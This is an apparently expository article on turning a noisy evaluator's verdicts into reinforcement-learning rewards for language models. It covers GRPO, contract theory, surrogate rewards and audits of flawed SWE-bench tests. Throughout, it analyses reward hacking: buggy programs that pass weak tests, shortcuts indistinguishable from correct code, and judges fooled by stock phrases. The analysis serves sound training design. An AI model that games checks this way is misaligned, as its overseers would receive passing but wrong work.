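# Setting an AI system's training reward from a noisy evaluator's judgements

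## From an evaluator's verdict to a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and adjusting it with an algorithm so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is called the reward. Developers of large language models use this method to make their models better at mathematics and programming, where a program can often compute the reward by comparing an answer with a key or by running code against tests. Researchers call such a reward verifiable, although the term slightly overstates its reliability, because the checker is itself a program or another model and makes mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026) stress this in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies.

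The designer decides what numerical reward to assign based on a judgement that may be wrong. The evaluator is whatever makes that judgement, such as a person, a model or a test script. Economists studied a similar problem decades ago, in which an employer must pay a worker without being able to watch the work. Machine learning researchers approached the designer's problem through statistics, as one of estimating what people value from noisy data. The two literatures differ in vocabulary and in what they measure.

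### One episode

The example in this section is a language model being trained to write Python. It follows the set-up in Zhang (2026). *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained small code models on 250 tasks from MBPP, a public collection of basic Python problems. Each MBPP task comes with an average of 3.1 tests. A separate project, EvalPlus, supplies about 105 tests per task for the same tasks.

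Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list. The model writes a program that sorts the list and returns the next-to-last element. This is wrong, because for the list 5, 5, 3 it returns 5 instead of 3. But the three tests that came with the task use lists without repeats, so the program passes all three. The evaluator reports a pass, the training script turns the pass into a reward of 1, and the algorithm shifts the model's weights so that programs like this one become more likely. An episode is one attempt followed by one judgement. If the model writes the same program in a later episode, it will pass again, because the tests have not changed.

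The algorithm updates the policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible output given a prompt. For a language model, the policy is the model with its current weights.

Zhang's update rule was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores attempts against each other. The policy writes several programs for the same task, eight in this case, and each reward $r_i$ becomes an "advantage":

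$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If three of the eight programs pass, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so every pass gets an advantage of about +1.29 and every fail about −0.77. If one of the three passes is the buggy sorting program, it gets +1.29 as well, exactly like the two correct ones.

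### Quality, verdict and reward

That episode involved a true quality (the program was wrong), a verdict (pass) and a reward (1). It is easy to use one name for two of these, but much of what follows depends on keeping all three distinct.

True quality is what the designer cares about. Researchers know it for certain only when they design the experiment to provide it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), for example, uses z for a program's correctness under an error-free checker and r for the reward from a deliberately noisy one. Other work needs a stand-in for true quality. Zhang uses the larger EvalPlus test set, although EvalPlus's own issue tracker records wrong reference solutions and wrong tests in it. Defining true quality also involves a decision. If the designer wants valid reasoning as well as right answers, then, as Gupta and Joshi observe, a checker makes an error when it passes a correct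 answer that the model reached through faulty steps.

The verdict is what the evaluator reports. Two numbers summarise a pass/fail evaluator's errors: the share of good outputs it passes and the share of bad outputs it passes. The designer can make the reward depend on the verdict, but not on the output's actual quality.

The reward is the number that the designer attaches to the verdict. In the running case, a pass is worth 1 and a fail 0, and many papers use one symbol for both verdict and reward. But the designer can choose other numbers. The coding experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), for instance, attach a reward of −0.25 to any response that lacks a properly marked block of code. This adds another possible verdict on which the reward can depend.

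With only two verdicts, the exact rewards make almost no difference under GRPO, as long as a pass gets a higher reward than a fail. Rewards of 1 and 0 produce the same advantages as 10 and 0, or 5 and −3, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any shift or stretch (apart from the tiny effect of $\epsilon$). With a third category, the designer has to choose how far the middle reward should sit from the other two, and that choice does affect the advantages.

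Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, give an example with more categories. They train two models together, a solver and an auditor. The solver either writes a program or abstains. The auditor either writes one test meant to expose a bug in the program or lets the program through. They assign each combined outcome a value, which expresses what the designer wants, and a separate reward for the solver. Here are four of the outcomes, with the default reward settings.

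| What happened | Value to the designer | Default reward to the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program, no flag | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Solver abstained | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wrong program, auditor caught it | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Wrong program, auditor missed it | −1.0 | 0.1 |

In each of the bottom two rows, the value and the reward have opposite signs. A caught bug is fairly good for the designer, since the safeguard worked, but the solver loses a full point for it. A missed bug is the worst event in the table, with a value of −1.0, but the default settings give the solver a reward of 0.1. An alternative schedule in the same study changes that reward to −0.55 and leaves the value unchanged. The difference in signs is consistent because the value ranks events by how much the designer likes them, while the designer picks the reward for its effect on later behaviour.

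Agarwal and colleagues can assign a separate reward to a missed bug only because they also run each program against reference tests. A designer who has only the auditor's verdict cannot distinguish the first row of the table from the last.

### Reward as a payment

Contract design, the economists' approach, treats the reward as a payment schedule. Its basic model is about hidden action: the agent chooses what to do, and the party paying for the work sees only the outcome. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, trace the model to work by Holmström in 1979 and by Grossman and Hart in 1983. A principal (the designer) faces an agent who can take one of several actions. Action $i$ costs the agent $c_i$ and leads to outcome $j$ with probability $q_{ij}$. Before the agent acts, the principal posts a list of payments $t_1,\dots,t_m$,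 one for each outcome category and none below zero. The agent's best response is the action with the highest expected payment net of its own cost:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \; \Big(\sum_j q_{ij}\,t_j - c_i\Big)$$

Their worked example has three actions, which we can think of as idling, moderate effort and high effort. Idling costs nothing and always leads to an outcome worth 0 to the principal. Moderate effort costs 1 and is equally likely to lead to an outcome worth 1 or one worth 7. High effort costs 2 and leads to the outcome worth 7 with probability 5/6 and the outcome worth 1 with probability 1/6.

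If the principal pays 0, 1 and 3 for the three outcomes, moderate effort earns the agent 2 on average, or 1 after its cost. High effort earns about 2.67, or 0.67 after its cost, so the agent's best response is moderate effort. If the principal raises the top payment from 3 to 5, moderate effort nets 2 and high effort nets about 2.33, so the agent switches to high effort even though the principal never sees its actions.

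The average outcome improves from 4 to 6, but the average payment rises from 2 to about 4.33, so the principal's net takings fall from 2 to about 1.67. An employer would mind this, but a developer training an AI system probably would not, because reward in training is a number in a computer and costs nothing to hand out. Theorems in this literature usually subtract payments from the principal's takings, and this subtraction has to be removed or reinterpreted before they apply to training.

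*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) models a literal hidden action. An agent receives a task, privately chooses which language model to run and how many tokens (units of generated text) to use, and pays for each token. The principal sees only how good the output is. The analogy is looser for a model in training, where the hidden part is whether a program handles the general case or uses a shortcut that three tests do not catch. The designer could in principle find out by reading each program, but a training run produces far too many to read.

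A bigger difference is where the agent's aims come from. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract that fails to cover every circumstance, and they note that human agents have their own interests while an AI system's goal comes from its designer. They argue that a conflict of interest still arises because the written reward differs from what people actually value, so a system can do well by the reward and badly by the people. Agarwal and colleagues use a weaker notion of incentive, counting a model as "incentivized" towards a behaviour only when the training signal locally makes that behaviour more probable. The contract theorems assume that the policy reaches its best response, but whether these local changes take it that far is an empirical question.

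### Reward as an estimate

In reward learning, people or other models score outputs or pick the better of two, and researchers fit a function, called the reward model, to those judgements. The reward model scores outputs that nobody has judged, and a training algorithm looks for a policy that maximises the score. On this view, the reward is an estimate of quality, and it is good to the extent that it is accurate. The evaluator's mistakes are measurement error, which the designer tries to average out or correct.

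The two readings can disagree even when the estimate is perfect. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model has two possible answers to a political question, a slanted one that it gives 90% of the time and a neutral one that it gives 10% of the time. The user's utility is 1 for the slanted answer and 2 for the neutral one. Training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, which developers include to keep the model fluent. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With a penalty weight of 1, the solution multiplies each answer's original probability by the exponential of its reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

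If the rewards equal the user's exact utilities, the probability of the neutral answer rises from 10% to about 23%, and the user's average utility is 1.23. If the rewards are instead 0 and 3, which misstate the utilities, the probability rises to about 69% and the average utility to 1.69.

The exaggerated reward works better because it counteracts the penalty for departing from the original model. In contract terms, this penalty is the agent's cost, so the designer has to offer more than the behaviour is worth to get it. This seems to be the clearest link between the two readings. The designer can't keep raising the reward, however, because a policy that moves too far from the original model tends towards reward hacking, where poor outputs receive high reward. Wang and colleagues cap the reward for this reason.

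### What learning costs

If the designer knows the evaluator's error rates and the agent's options, they can calculate the reward. Usually the designer knows neither and has to proceed by trial and error. In each round, the designer sets a reward schedule, observes one outcome, and adjusts the schedule.

Regret measures how much this trying costs. Write $U(s)$ for the designer's expected value under schedule $s$, and $s^*$ for the best single schedule, which the designer could name only in hindsight. Over $T$ rounds,

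$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(U(s^*) - U(s_t)\big).$$

A shortfall of 0.1 a round over 1,000 rounds is a regret of 100. If the shortfall never shrinks, regret grows in proportion to $T$ and the designer has learned nothing useful. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall approaches zero. If, for example, regret grows like $T^{2/3}$, it is 100 after 1,000 rounds, an average of 0.1 a round, and 10,000 after a million rounds, an average of 0.01. Regret is meaningful only if values lie on a fixed scale, normally 0 to 1. It is measured against $s^*$, the best schedule of some permitted kind, so a designer who considers only poor schedules can have very low regret and a poor result.

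Sample complexity is the number of observations the designer needs to come within a stated error of the best choice. Unlike regret, it doesn't count what was lost along the way. For a single schedule whose value varies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far a sample average strays) gives 185 independent observations to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Halving the error to 0.05 takes four times the data, or 738 observations. The two terms are sometimes mixed. *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (2022) states its bound for simple contracts as a sum of shortfalls over $T$ rounds, which is regret in the sense used here.

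The unit $T$ counts rounds, not episodes. In the main experiment of Agarwal and colleagues, a controller picks one of eight reward schedules and holds it fixed while the solver goes through 75 update steps, using groups of eight attempts at a task, and the auditor goes through another 75. The controller then checks how the pair performs on held-out tasks and picks again. One round contains hundreds of episodes, and the whole run has 80 rounds. At $T = 80$, a regret of $T^{2/3}$ is an average shortfall of about 0.23 per round on a scale of 0 to 1, so a guarantee that seems strong for a million rounds may be of very little use for a run of this size.

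Rounds have to be long because the model needs many episodes to adapt to a new schedule. A designer who switches too early is measuring behaviour left over from the old one. This problem doesn't arise in the basic contract model, where the agent best-responds at once. That agent also carries nothing over between rounds, whereas a model in training keeps its weights, so the same schedule can have a different value in round 60 than in round 5. Agarwal and colleagues account for this change by discounting old observations by a factor of 0.9 per round, which leaves a result from ten rounds back with about a third of its original weight.

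The designer also needs a way to learn how good each schedule is. In the contract model, each outcome has a known value to the principal, so seeing the outcome is enough. The value of a pass from a fallible checker depends on whether the program is right. A correct program is valuable, but one like the sorting program with the bug has zero or negative value. A designer who ranks schedules by their pass rates may therefore choose the one that produces the most convincing wrong programs. To rank them by quality, the designer needs either a better check on at least a sample of the outputs, such as the hundred-odd extra tests in the MBPP case, or enough knowledge of the checker's errors to correct for them.

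## Random evaluator error and how to correct for it

Here, an evaluator's errors are random if nothing about the output affects how often they occur, except possibly its quality. For example, a grader might mark one in ten correct answers wrong, whatever their topic or style. A designer who knows the error rates can set rewards that are correct on average, although individual rewards become noisier. Estimating the error rates is usually harder than correcting for them.

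### Noise on a score

Suppose several graders score an essay out of 10, and the essay deserves the score $\theta$. The $k$-th judgement is

$$s_k = \theta + b + u + \varepsilon_k.$$

The last term, $\varepsilon_k$, is noise that differs with every judgement and averages out to zero. The bias $b$ is the same for every essay, as when graders give everyone half a point too much. The error $u$ varies from essay to essay, but all judgements of the same essay share it. Five graders who work from the same faulty answer key share an error like this, and so do five copies of a judge model that overrates long answers.

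A constant bias $b$ often does no harm. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes $b$. But if a system can abstain for a fixed reward, a generous evaluator can make a poor attempt earn more reward than abstaining.

Averaging $n$ judgements leaves $b$ and $u$ as they were and shrinks only the noise:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s} - \theta) = \text{Var}(u) + \frac{\text{Var}(\varepsilon)}{n}.$$

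If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points and the shared error has a standard deviation of 1 point, the typical error, ignoring bias, is about 2.2 points for a single judgement, 1.4 for the average of four, and 1.02 for the average of a hundred. Averaging more judgements cannot reduce the typical error below 1 point.

### Errors in a pass/fail verdict

Noise on a pass/fail verdict can't have a mean of zero for every output. Write $Z = 1$ for a good output and $Z = 0$ for a bad one, and $V = 1$ for a pass and $V = 0$ for a fail. An error on a good output can only lower the verdict, and an error on a bad output can only raise it. The model therefore needs both of the shares introduced earlier: the true-positive rate (TPR) for good outputs that pass and the false-positive rate (FPR) for bad ones that pass. The expected verdict is

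$$E[V \mid Z] = \text{FPR} + J\,Z, \qquad J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

$J$ is Youden's index. It equals 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs equally often. A negative $J$ means that bad outputs pass more often than good ones, and in the analysis in *Rate or Fate?* the sign of $J$ determines whether GRPO training improves a model or makes it worse. (An evaluator that compares two outputs instead of judging one has a different error, which is to prefer the worse of the two.)

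Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, explain that the model assumes that the two rates are the same for every prompt and response, and that once we know whether a response is correct, nothing else about it affects the chance of an error. Ordinary test suites break the second assumption. The buggy sorting program from the earlier example passes its three tests every time, so that error is not random. For a checker like this, TPR and FPR are proportions across a whole population of outputs, and the errors are "random" only in the sense that the designer doesn't know which outputs the checker gets wrong. The proportions change if the population does, and a system in training can drift towards the outputs that the checker wrongly passes.

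### What a majority vote buys

Take five judges who are each right 80% of the time, on good and bad outputs alike, and whose errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{5-k} = 0.942.$$

Five judges thus cut the error rate from 20% to 5.8%, and eleven would cut it to 1.2%.

The judges may instead share some of their errors. If each is still right 80% of the time overall, but all are wrong together on one output in ten and err independently on the rest, then each must be right on 88.9% of the rest. A majority vote is then right 89.0% of the time with five judges and just under 90% with a thousand. A designer who looks only at the verdicts could easily miss these shared errors, because the judges agree perfectly on the outputs where they all fail.

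Voting also works only if both error rates are below one half. If each judge passes two thirds of bad outputs, the majority of five passes 79% of them, so voting makes this error more common.

### A reward that is right on average

Suppose the designer knows TPR and FPR and wants a reward that averages 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one. Let $r_P$ be the reward for a pass and $r_F$ the reward for a fail. The two requirements are

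$$\text{TPR}\cdot r_P + (1-\text{TPR})\,r_F = 1,$$
$$\text{FPR}\cdot r_P + (1-\text{FPR})\,r_F = 0.$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives $J(r_P - r_F) = 1$, so a pass has to pay $1/J$ more than a fail. Putting $r_P = r_F + 1/J$ into the second line then gives

$$r_F = -\frac{\text{FPR}}{J}, \qquad r_P = \frac{1-\text{FPR}}{J}.$$

If an output is good with probability $p$, its expected reward is $p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p$. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) calls a reward built this way a surrogate reward.

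With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, $J$ is 0.7, and the reward is 1.143 for a pass and −0.286 for a fail. A bad program receives 1.143 a fifth of the time and −0.286 the rest of the time, so its average reward is 0. A good program's average reward is $0.9 \times 1.143 - 0.1 \times 0.286 = 1$.

The correction affects which option earns the most on average when an alternative to submitting a program has a fixed reward. Suppose the system gets a reward of 0.1 for abstaining. With uncorrected rewards of 1 and 0, a program that is certainly wrong still earns 0.2 on average, which is more than abstaining earns. With the surrogate reward, it earns 0 on average, and submitting a program is better than abstaining only if the chance that it is correct is above 10%. The designer can use the same arithmetic to calculate the share of correct programs from a pass rate. If 41% of programs pass, then $(0.41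 - 0.2)/0.7$, or 30%, are correct.

With only two possible verdicts, the correction has almost no effect under ordinary GRPO. It only shifts and rescales the verdict, and GRPO undoes both when it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues point this out, so their corrected runs skip the division. By default, though, those runs still subtract the average of the other rewards in the group, which removes the shift. If all prompts share one pair of error rates, the correction then only makes the update step larger. Any advantage of these runs over uncorrected GRPO may therefore come more from skipping the division than from the correction.

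### Origins, and more than two grades

The formula comes from research on classifiers that learn from wrongly labelled examples. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues studied labels that flip with one probability in the positive class and another in the negative class. A classifier learns by minimising a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is given the label. They replaced this loss with a weighted combination of the losses for the observed label and the opposite label, and proved that the combination's average over the flips equals the loss under the true label. Substituting 1 and 0 for the two losses gives the payments above. On one synthetic data set, their methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

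Wang, Liu and Li carried the idea over to reinforcement learning and extended it to any number of grades. They collect the error rates in a confusion matrix $C$, whose entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the probability that an output of true grade $j$ receives grade $k$. If $R$ lists the rewards that the designer would give for the true grades, the surrogate rewards are

$$\hat{R} = C^{-1}R,$$

provided that $C$ has an inverse. With two grades this is the same condition as $J \neq 0$, because the determinant of $C$ is $J$.

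For an example with three grades, suppose poor, middling and good outputs are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. The evaluator grades middling and good outputs correctly but calls 40% of poor ones middling. The surrogate keeps the rewards for middling and good at 0.5 and 1 but lowers the reward for poor to −0.333. The average reward for a poor output is then $0.6 \times (-0.333) + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0$, which is its true value. This correction widens the gap between poor and middling but not the gap between middling and good, so, unlike the two-grade correction, it is not cancelled by GRPO's standardisation.

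For scores on a continuous scale, the designer must also cut the scale into intervals and treat each interval as a grade. Finer intervals lose less detail but require the designer to estimate a larger matrix. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) builds on this approach and notes that errors of this general form can change which policy is best. Pass/fail errors with fixed rates and a positive $J$ cannot change the best policy, because the expected verdict always rises with the chance that the output is good.

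### The price in variance

Subtracting a constant leaves a variance unchanged, and dividing by $J$ divides it by $J^2$. The surrogate is $(V - \text{FPR})/J$, so

$$\text{Var}(\hat{R}) = \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{J^2}.$$

At $J = 0.7$, the surrogate's variance is 2.04 times the raw verdict's. If half the programs are correct, 55% pass, so the raw verdict has a variance of $0.55 \times 0.45 = 0.2475$ and the surrogate has a variance of 0.505. An error-free checker's verdict would have a variance of 0.25. A designer estimating the share of correct programs therefore needs about 202 attempts to be as certain as they would be after 100 with an error-free checker.

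The number of attempts needed rises quickly as $J$ falls. A checker with a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45 has a $J$ of 0.1, so the surrogate reward is 5.5 for a pass and −4.5 for a fail. Reaching the same precision then takes 10,000 attempts. The reward is still right on average, but that helps little in a training run of ordinary length.

Wang, Liu and Li prove a matching result for a form of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. Their upper bound on the number of samples it needs grows by a factor of order $1/\det(C)^2$, or $1/J^2$ with two grades. They also suggest mixing the surrogate with the uncorrected reward, which adds some bias but reduces variance. In their tests on five Atari games, using the estimated surrogate raised a standard training algorithm's average score by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%.

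### When the assumed rates are wrong

The table shows the effect of wrong guesses when the true TPR is 0.9 and the true FPR is 0.2. The last two columns give the average reward that good and bad outputs receive.

| Assumed TPR, FPR | Pass pays | Fail pays | Good output averages | Bad output averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2 (correct) | 1.143 | −0.286 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1.125 | −0.125 | 1.00 | 0.125 |
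| 0.9, 0.3 | 1.167 | −0.500 | 1.00 | −0.167 |
| 0.7, 0.2 | 1.600 | −0.400 | 1.40 | 0.00 |
| 1.0, 0.0 (no correction) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Good outputs earn more than bad ones in every row. As long as the true and the assumed $J$ are both positive, a wrong guess shifts and rescales the rewards but cannot reverse their order. Overestimating the noise is probably the worse mistake, because it makes the assumed $J$ too small, which inflates every reward and its variance. Cai and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a small mathematics model with artificial noise (a true FPR of 0.1 and TPR of 0.8) and gave the correction the wrong error rates. Accuracy held up when the assumed noise was too low and fell when it was too high.

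Using a single pair of rates when the rates differ between kinds of answer causes a more serious problem. In another of their experiments, the FPR was 0.2 throughout, but the checker passed 95% of correct answers in low-risk formats and only 55% of those in high-risk formats, such as an answer without the expected box around it. Suppose half the correct answers are of each kind and the designer corrects with the average TPR of 0.75. A correct answer then receives an average reward of 1.36 in a low-risk format and 0.64 in a high-risk one, so the corrected reward still depends on formatting. The corrected runs still did better than the uncorrected one in this setting, but they had a bias that more data would not remove.

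*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) lets both rates vary by prompt in its theory. This is more realistic, since some tasks have far better tests than others, but the designer then needs to estimate the rates for each prompt or at least each type of prompt.

### Finding the error rates

Verdicts alone don't reveal the rates. If 55% of programs pass, the checker may have a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, with half the programs correct. Or it may be perfect, with 55% of the programs correct. A TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, with 75% correct, also gives a pass rate of 55%. The designer has one equation,

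$$\text{pass rate} = \text{FPR} + J\,p,$$

and three unknowns, and a million more verdicts would only pin down the left-hand side. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) states the general point, that nobody can identify the matrix of error rates without some additional assumption.

One such assumption is that several judges assess each output and err independently. Two judges can produce four patterns of verdicts, whose frequencies must add up to 1, so the designer observes three free numbers. But there are five unknowns: two error rates for each judge and the share of good outputs. With three judges, there are seven free numbers and seven unknowns. *InstanT* (2023) proves that three labels per example are necessary and sufficient, provided each is informative, which for pass/fail verdicts means that $J$ is not zero. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy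 Label Learning* (2023) objects that this condition may not hold, and that the result may fail when two annotators have the same error rates.

Independence seems to be the weaker assumption for AI judges. If three judge models all rate confident prose highly, the method will count their agreement as evidence of quality and estimate low error rates. Running one test suite three times gives no new information unless its results vary between runs.

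A more dependable approach is to establish the truth for a sample of outputs by some better means, such as a much larger test suite or a careful expert, and compare it with the evaluator's verdicts. If a random sample of $n$ outputs contains $n_1$ good and $n_0$ bad ones, the estimated TPR is the share of the $n_1$ that the evaluator passed, and the estimated FPR is the share of the $n_0$ that it passed. The standard error of the estimated $J$ is

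$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1} + \frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}}.$$

With 100 good and 100 bad outputs and the rates from the example, the standard error of $J$ is 0.05. The 95% interval for $J$ runs from about 0.6 to 0.8, so $1/J$ could be from 1.25 to 1.67. Halving the width of the interval takes 800 outputs in total. If only 5% of outputs are good, a sample of 200 contains about ten good ones, and the standard error doubles to 0.10.

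Cai and colleagues use a version that needs fewer resources during training. A rule-based checker judges every answer, and a small language model rechecks a random fraction of the rejected ones. Suppose the checker passes 400 answers out of 1,000 and rejects 600, and the second model rechecks 60 of the rejected ones and finds 15 correct. Scaling up by ten gives 150 wrongly rejected answers, so the estimated share of correct answers that the checker rejects is $150/(150+400)$, or 27%. The calculation assumes that every passed answer is correct and that the second model makes no mistakes, so any errors that model makes affect the estimate directly. Cai and colleagues repeat the calculation throughout training and smooth the results, since the rates can change as the policy does.

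### How often current evaluators err

Few published figures are TPRs or FPRs, and the others are easy to misread. For example, Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of a mathematics data set in which 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. This is a share of the rejected answers, so the TPR it implies depends on how many answers the checker rejected. Assuming the checker passed no wrong answers, its TPR would be 72% if it rejected half of all answers, but only 23% if it rejected 90%.

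For judge models, they cite false-positive rates of 35% to 66.8% on answers that open with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. At 66.8%, $J$ can be at most 0.33, even if the judge passes every correct answer, and the surrogate has at least nine times the variance of the raw verdict. Because the opening phrase triggers the error, these rates don't apply to answers in general, and a single FPR for all answers would describe the error badly.

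The most detailed recent evidence of errors in test suites comes from coding benchmarks, which developers use to measure models but which resemble the tasks models train on. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks drawn from real issues in open-source Python projects, and it uses hidden tests to check whether a model's code change is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks, each reviewed by at least six engineers. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The tests required particular implementation details in 35.5% of the audited tasks, checked for functions that the task description didn't mention in 18.8%, and had miscellaneous problems in the remaining 5.1%. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description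 never mentions, so a correct program that uses another name fails.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Tasks with unfair tests are bound to be common among them. The audit found flaws in about 82 of the full 500 tasks, or 16%, and did not examine the other 362. It also measured the share of flawed tasks, not the share of wrong verdicts. It probably found few tests that are too lenient, since a model would tend to pass those consistently.

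OpenAI's later and broader audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, examined the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, and estimated that about 30% are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and engineers then reviewed. This audit provides some evidence on leniency. The engineers named tests that accept incomplete solutions as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents' review put the figure at 4.1%.

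The two audits also found disagreement between human raters and other reviewers. Three experts independently reviewed each candidate task for SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI accepted it, but later reviewers found flaws in at least 16% of the accepted tasks, though they may have applied a stricter standard. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers flagged 249 tasks as broken and the agents' review flagged 200. In 74% of cases, the engineers' labels overlapped with the categories that the agents had flagged. These figures measure disagreement, and without a trusted answer for each task they don't show whether the engineers flagged too many tasks or the agents too few.

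## The best payment schedule when the error rates are known

The surrogate reward equals quality on average, but this doesn't determine how large the reward must be for an agent to prefer careful work to something easier. The designer can use contract theory to calculate that size exactly if they know the evaluator's error rates, how much effort each action takes the agent, and how often each action leads to good work.

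In the hidden-action model, action $i$ has cost $c_i$ and leads to outcome $j$ with probability $q_{ij}$, and the designer pays $t_j \ge 0$ for that outcome. When the designer sees only verdicts, the outcomes are the possible verdicts, and $q_{ij}$ combines the action's effect on quality with the evaluator's mistakes. If action $i$ produces good output with probability $p_i$, it earns a pass with probability $\text{FPR} + J\,p_i$.

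### The cheapest schedule for each action

The designer takes each action in turn and finds the lowest average payment that makes the agent choose it. For action $i$, the problem is

$$\min_t \sum_j q_{ij}t_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j q_{ij}t_j - c_i \;\ge\; \sum_j q_{i'j}t_j - c_{i'} \;\text{ for all } i' \neq i, \qquad t_j \ge 0.$$

This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The designer solves one for each action, subtracts the minimum payment from the action's average value, and picks the action with the largest remainder. Dütting and colleagues credit this method to Grossman and Hart.

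In their three-action example, the outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 7. For high effort to beat moderate effort, the top payment must exceed the middle one by at least 3, so the cheapest schedule is 0, 0 and 3. High effort then costs the designer 2.5 on average and leaves 3.5 of its average value of 6. Moderate effort needs an average payment of only 1 but leaves 3, and idling leaves nothing. The best schedule therefore pays 3 for the top outcome only. (The agent is then indifferent between moderate and high effort. The theory assumes that it picks the one the designer prefers, and a payment slightly above 3 would make sure of it.)

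With two actions, the designer should pay for only one outcome. Call the actions H (high effort) and L (low effort). A payment of $t$ on outcome $j$ widens the gap between the agent's two options by $(q_{Hj} - q_{Lj})\,t$ and costs the designer $q_{Hj}\,t$ on average. Each unit of incentive therefore costs

$$\frac{q_{Hj}}{q_{Hj}-q_{Lj}} = \frac{1}{1 - q_{Lj}/q_{Hj}},$$

which is lowest for the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio $q_{Hj}/q_{Lj}$. The same rule works in the three-action example, because idling always leads to the worthless outcome. High effort is 5/3 times as likely as moderate effort to produce the top outcome and only 1/3 as likely to produce the middle one. With more actions, the designer may have to pay for several outcomes, but Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, explain that $n$ actions never require more than $n-1$ non-zero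 payments.

No payment schedule can induce an action if a mixture of other actions produces the same outcome probabilities with less effort on average. Suppose a shortcut passes a task's three tests exactly as often as a correct general program and is easier to write. Then no payment based on those tests can make the agent prefer the general program.

### What the evaluator's errors cost

Suppose effort costs the agent 0.2 and raises the chance of a good output from 0.3 to 0.9. A good output is worth 1 to the designer and a bad one 0. With a perfect evaluator and a payment of $t$ per pass, effort raises the agent's expected payment by $0.6\,t$, so $t$ must be at least 1/3 to cover its cost. At that minimum, an agent that makes the effort earns the payment 90% of the time, for an average of 0.30.

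The evaluator now has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2. The pass rate is 83% with effort and 41% without. The payment must be at least $0.2/0.42 = 0.476$, and at that minimum the average payment is $0.83 \times 0.476 = 0.395$.

In general, the noise shrinks the difference in pass rates from 0.6 to $0.6J$. The payment per pass becomes $1/(3J)$, and the average payment is

$$\frac{\text{FPR} + 0.9J}{3J} = \frac{1}{3}\left(0.9 + \frac{\text{FPR}}{J}\right).$$

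| TPR | FPR | $J$ | Payment per pass | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.300 |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.417 | 0.383 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.476 | 0.395 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.741 | 0.670 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.111 | 0.633 |

An evaluator that wrongly fails half of all good outputs, and never passes a bad one, doesn't raise the average payment, because the agent earns the payment half as often and the designer doubles it. This works only if the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares about its average payment and not about how much the payment varies. False passes raise the average payment because they reward the agent for bad work, which is more common without effort. When there are false passes, false fails also raise the average payment, as the rows with an FPR of 0.2 show.

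The designer might decide not to pay for effort. With a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.5, paying for effort leaves them $0.9 - 0.670 = 0.230$, less than the 0.3 they would get by paying nothing.

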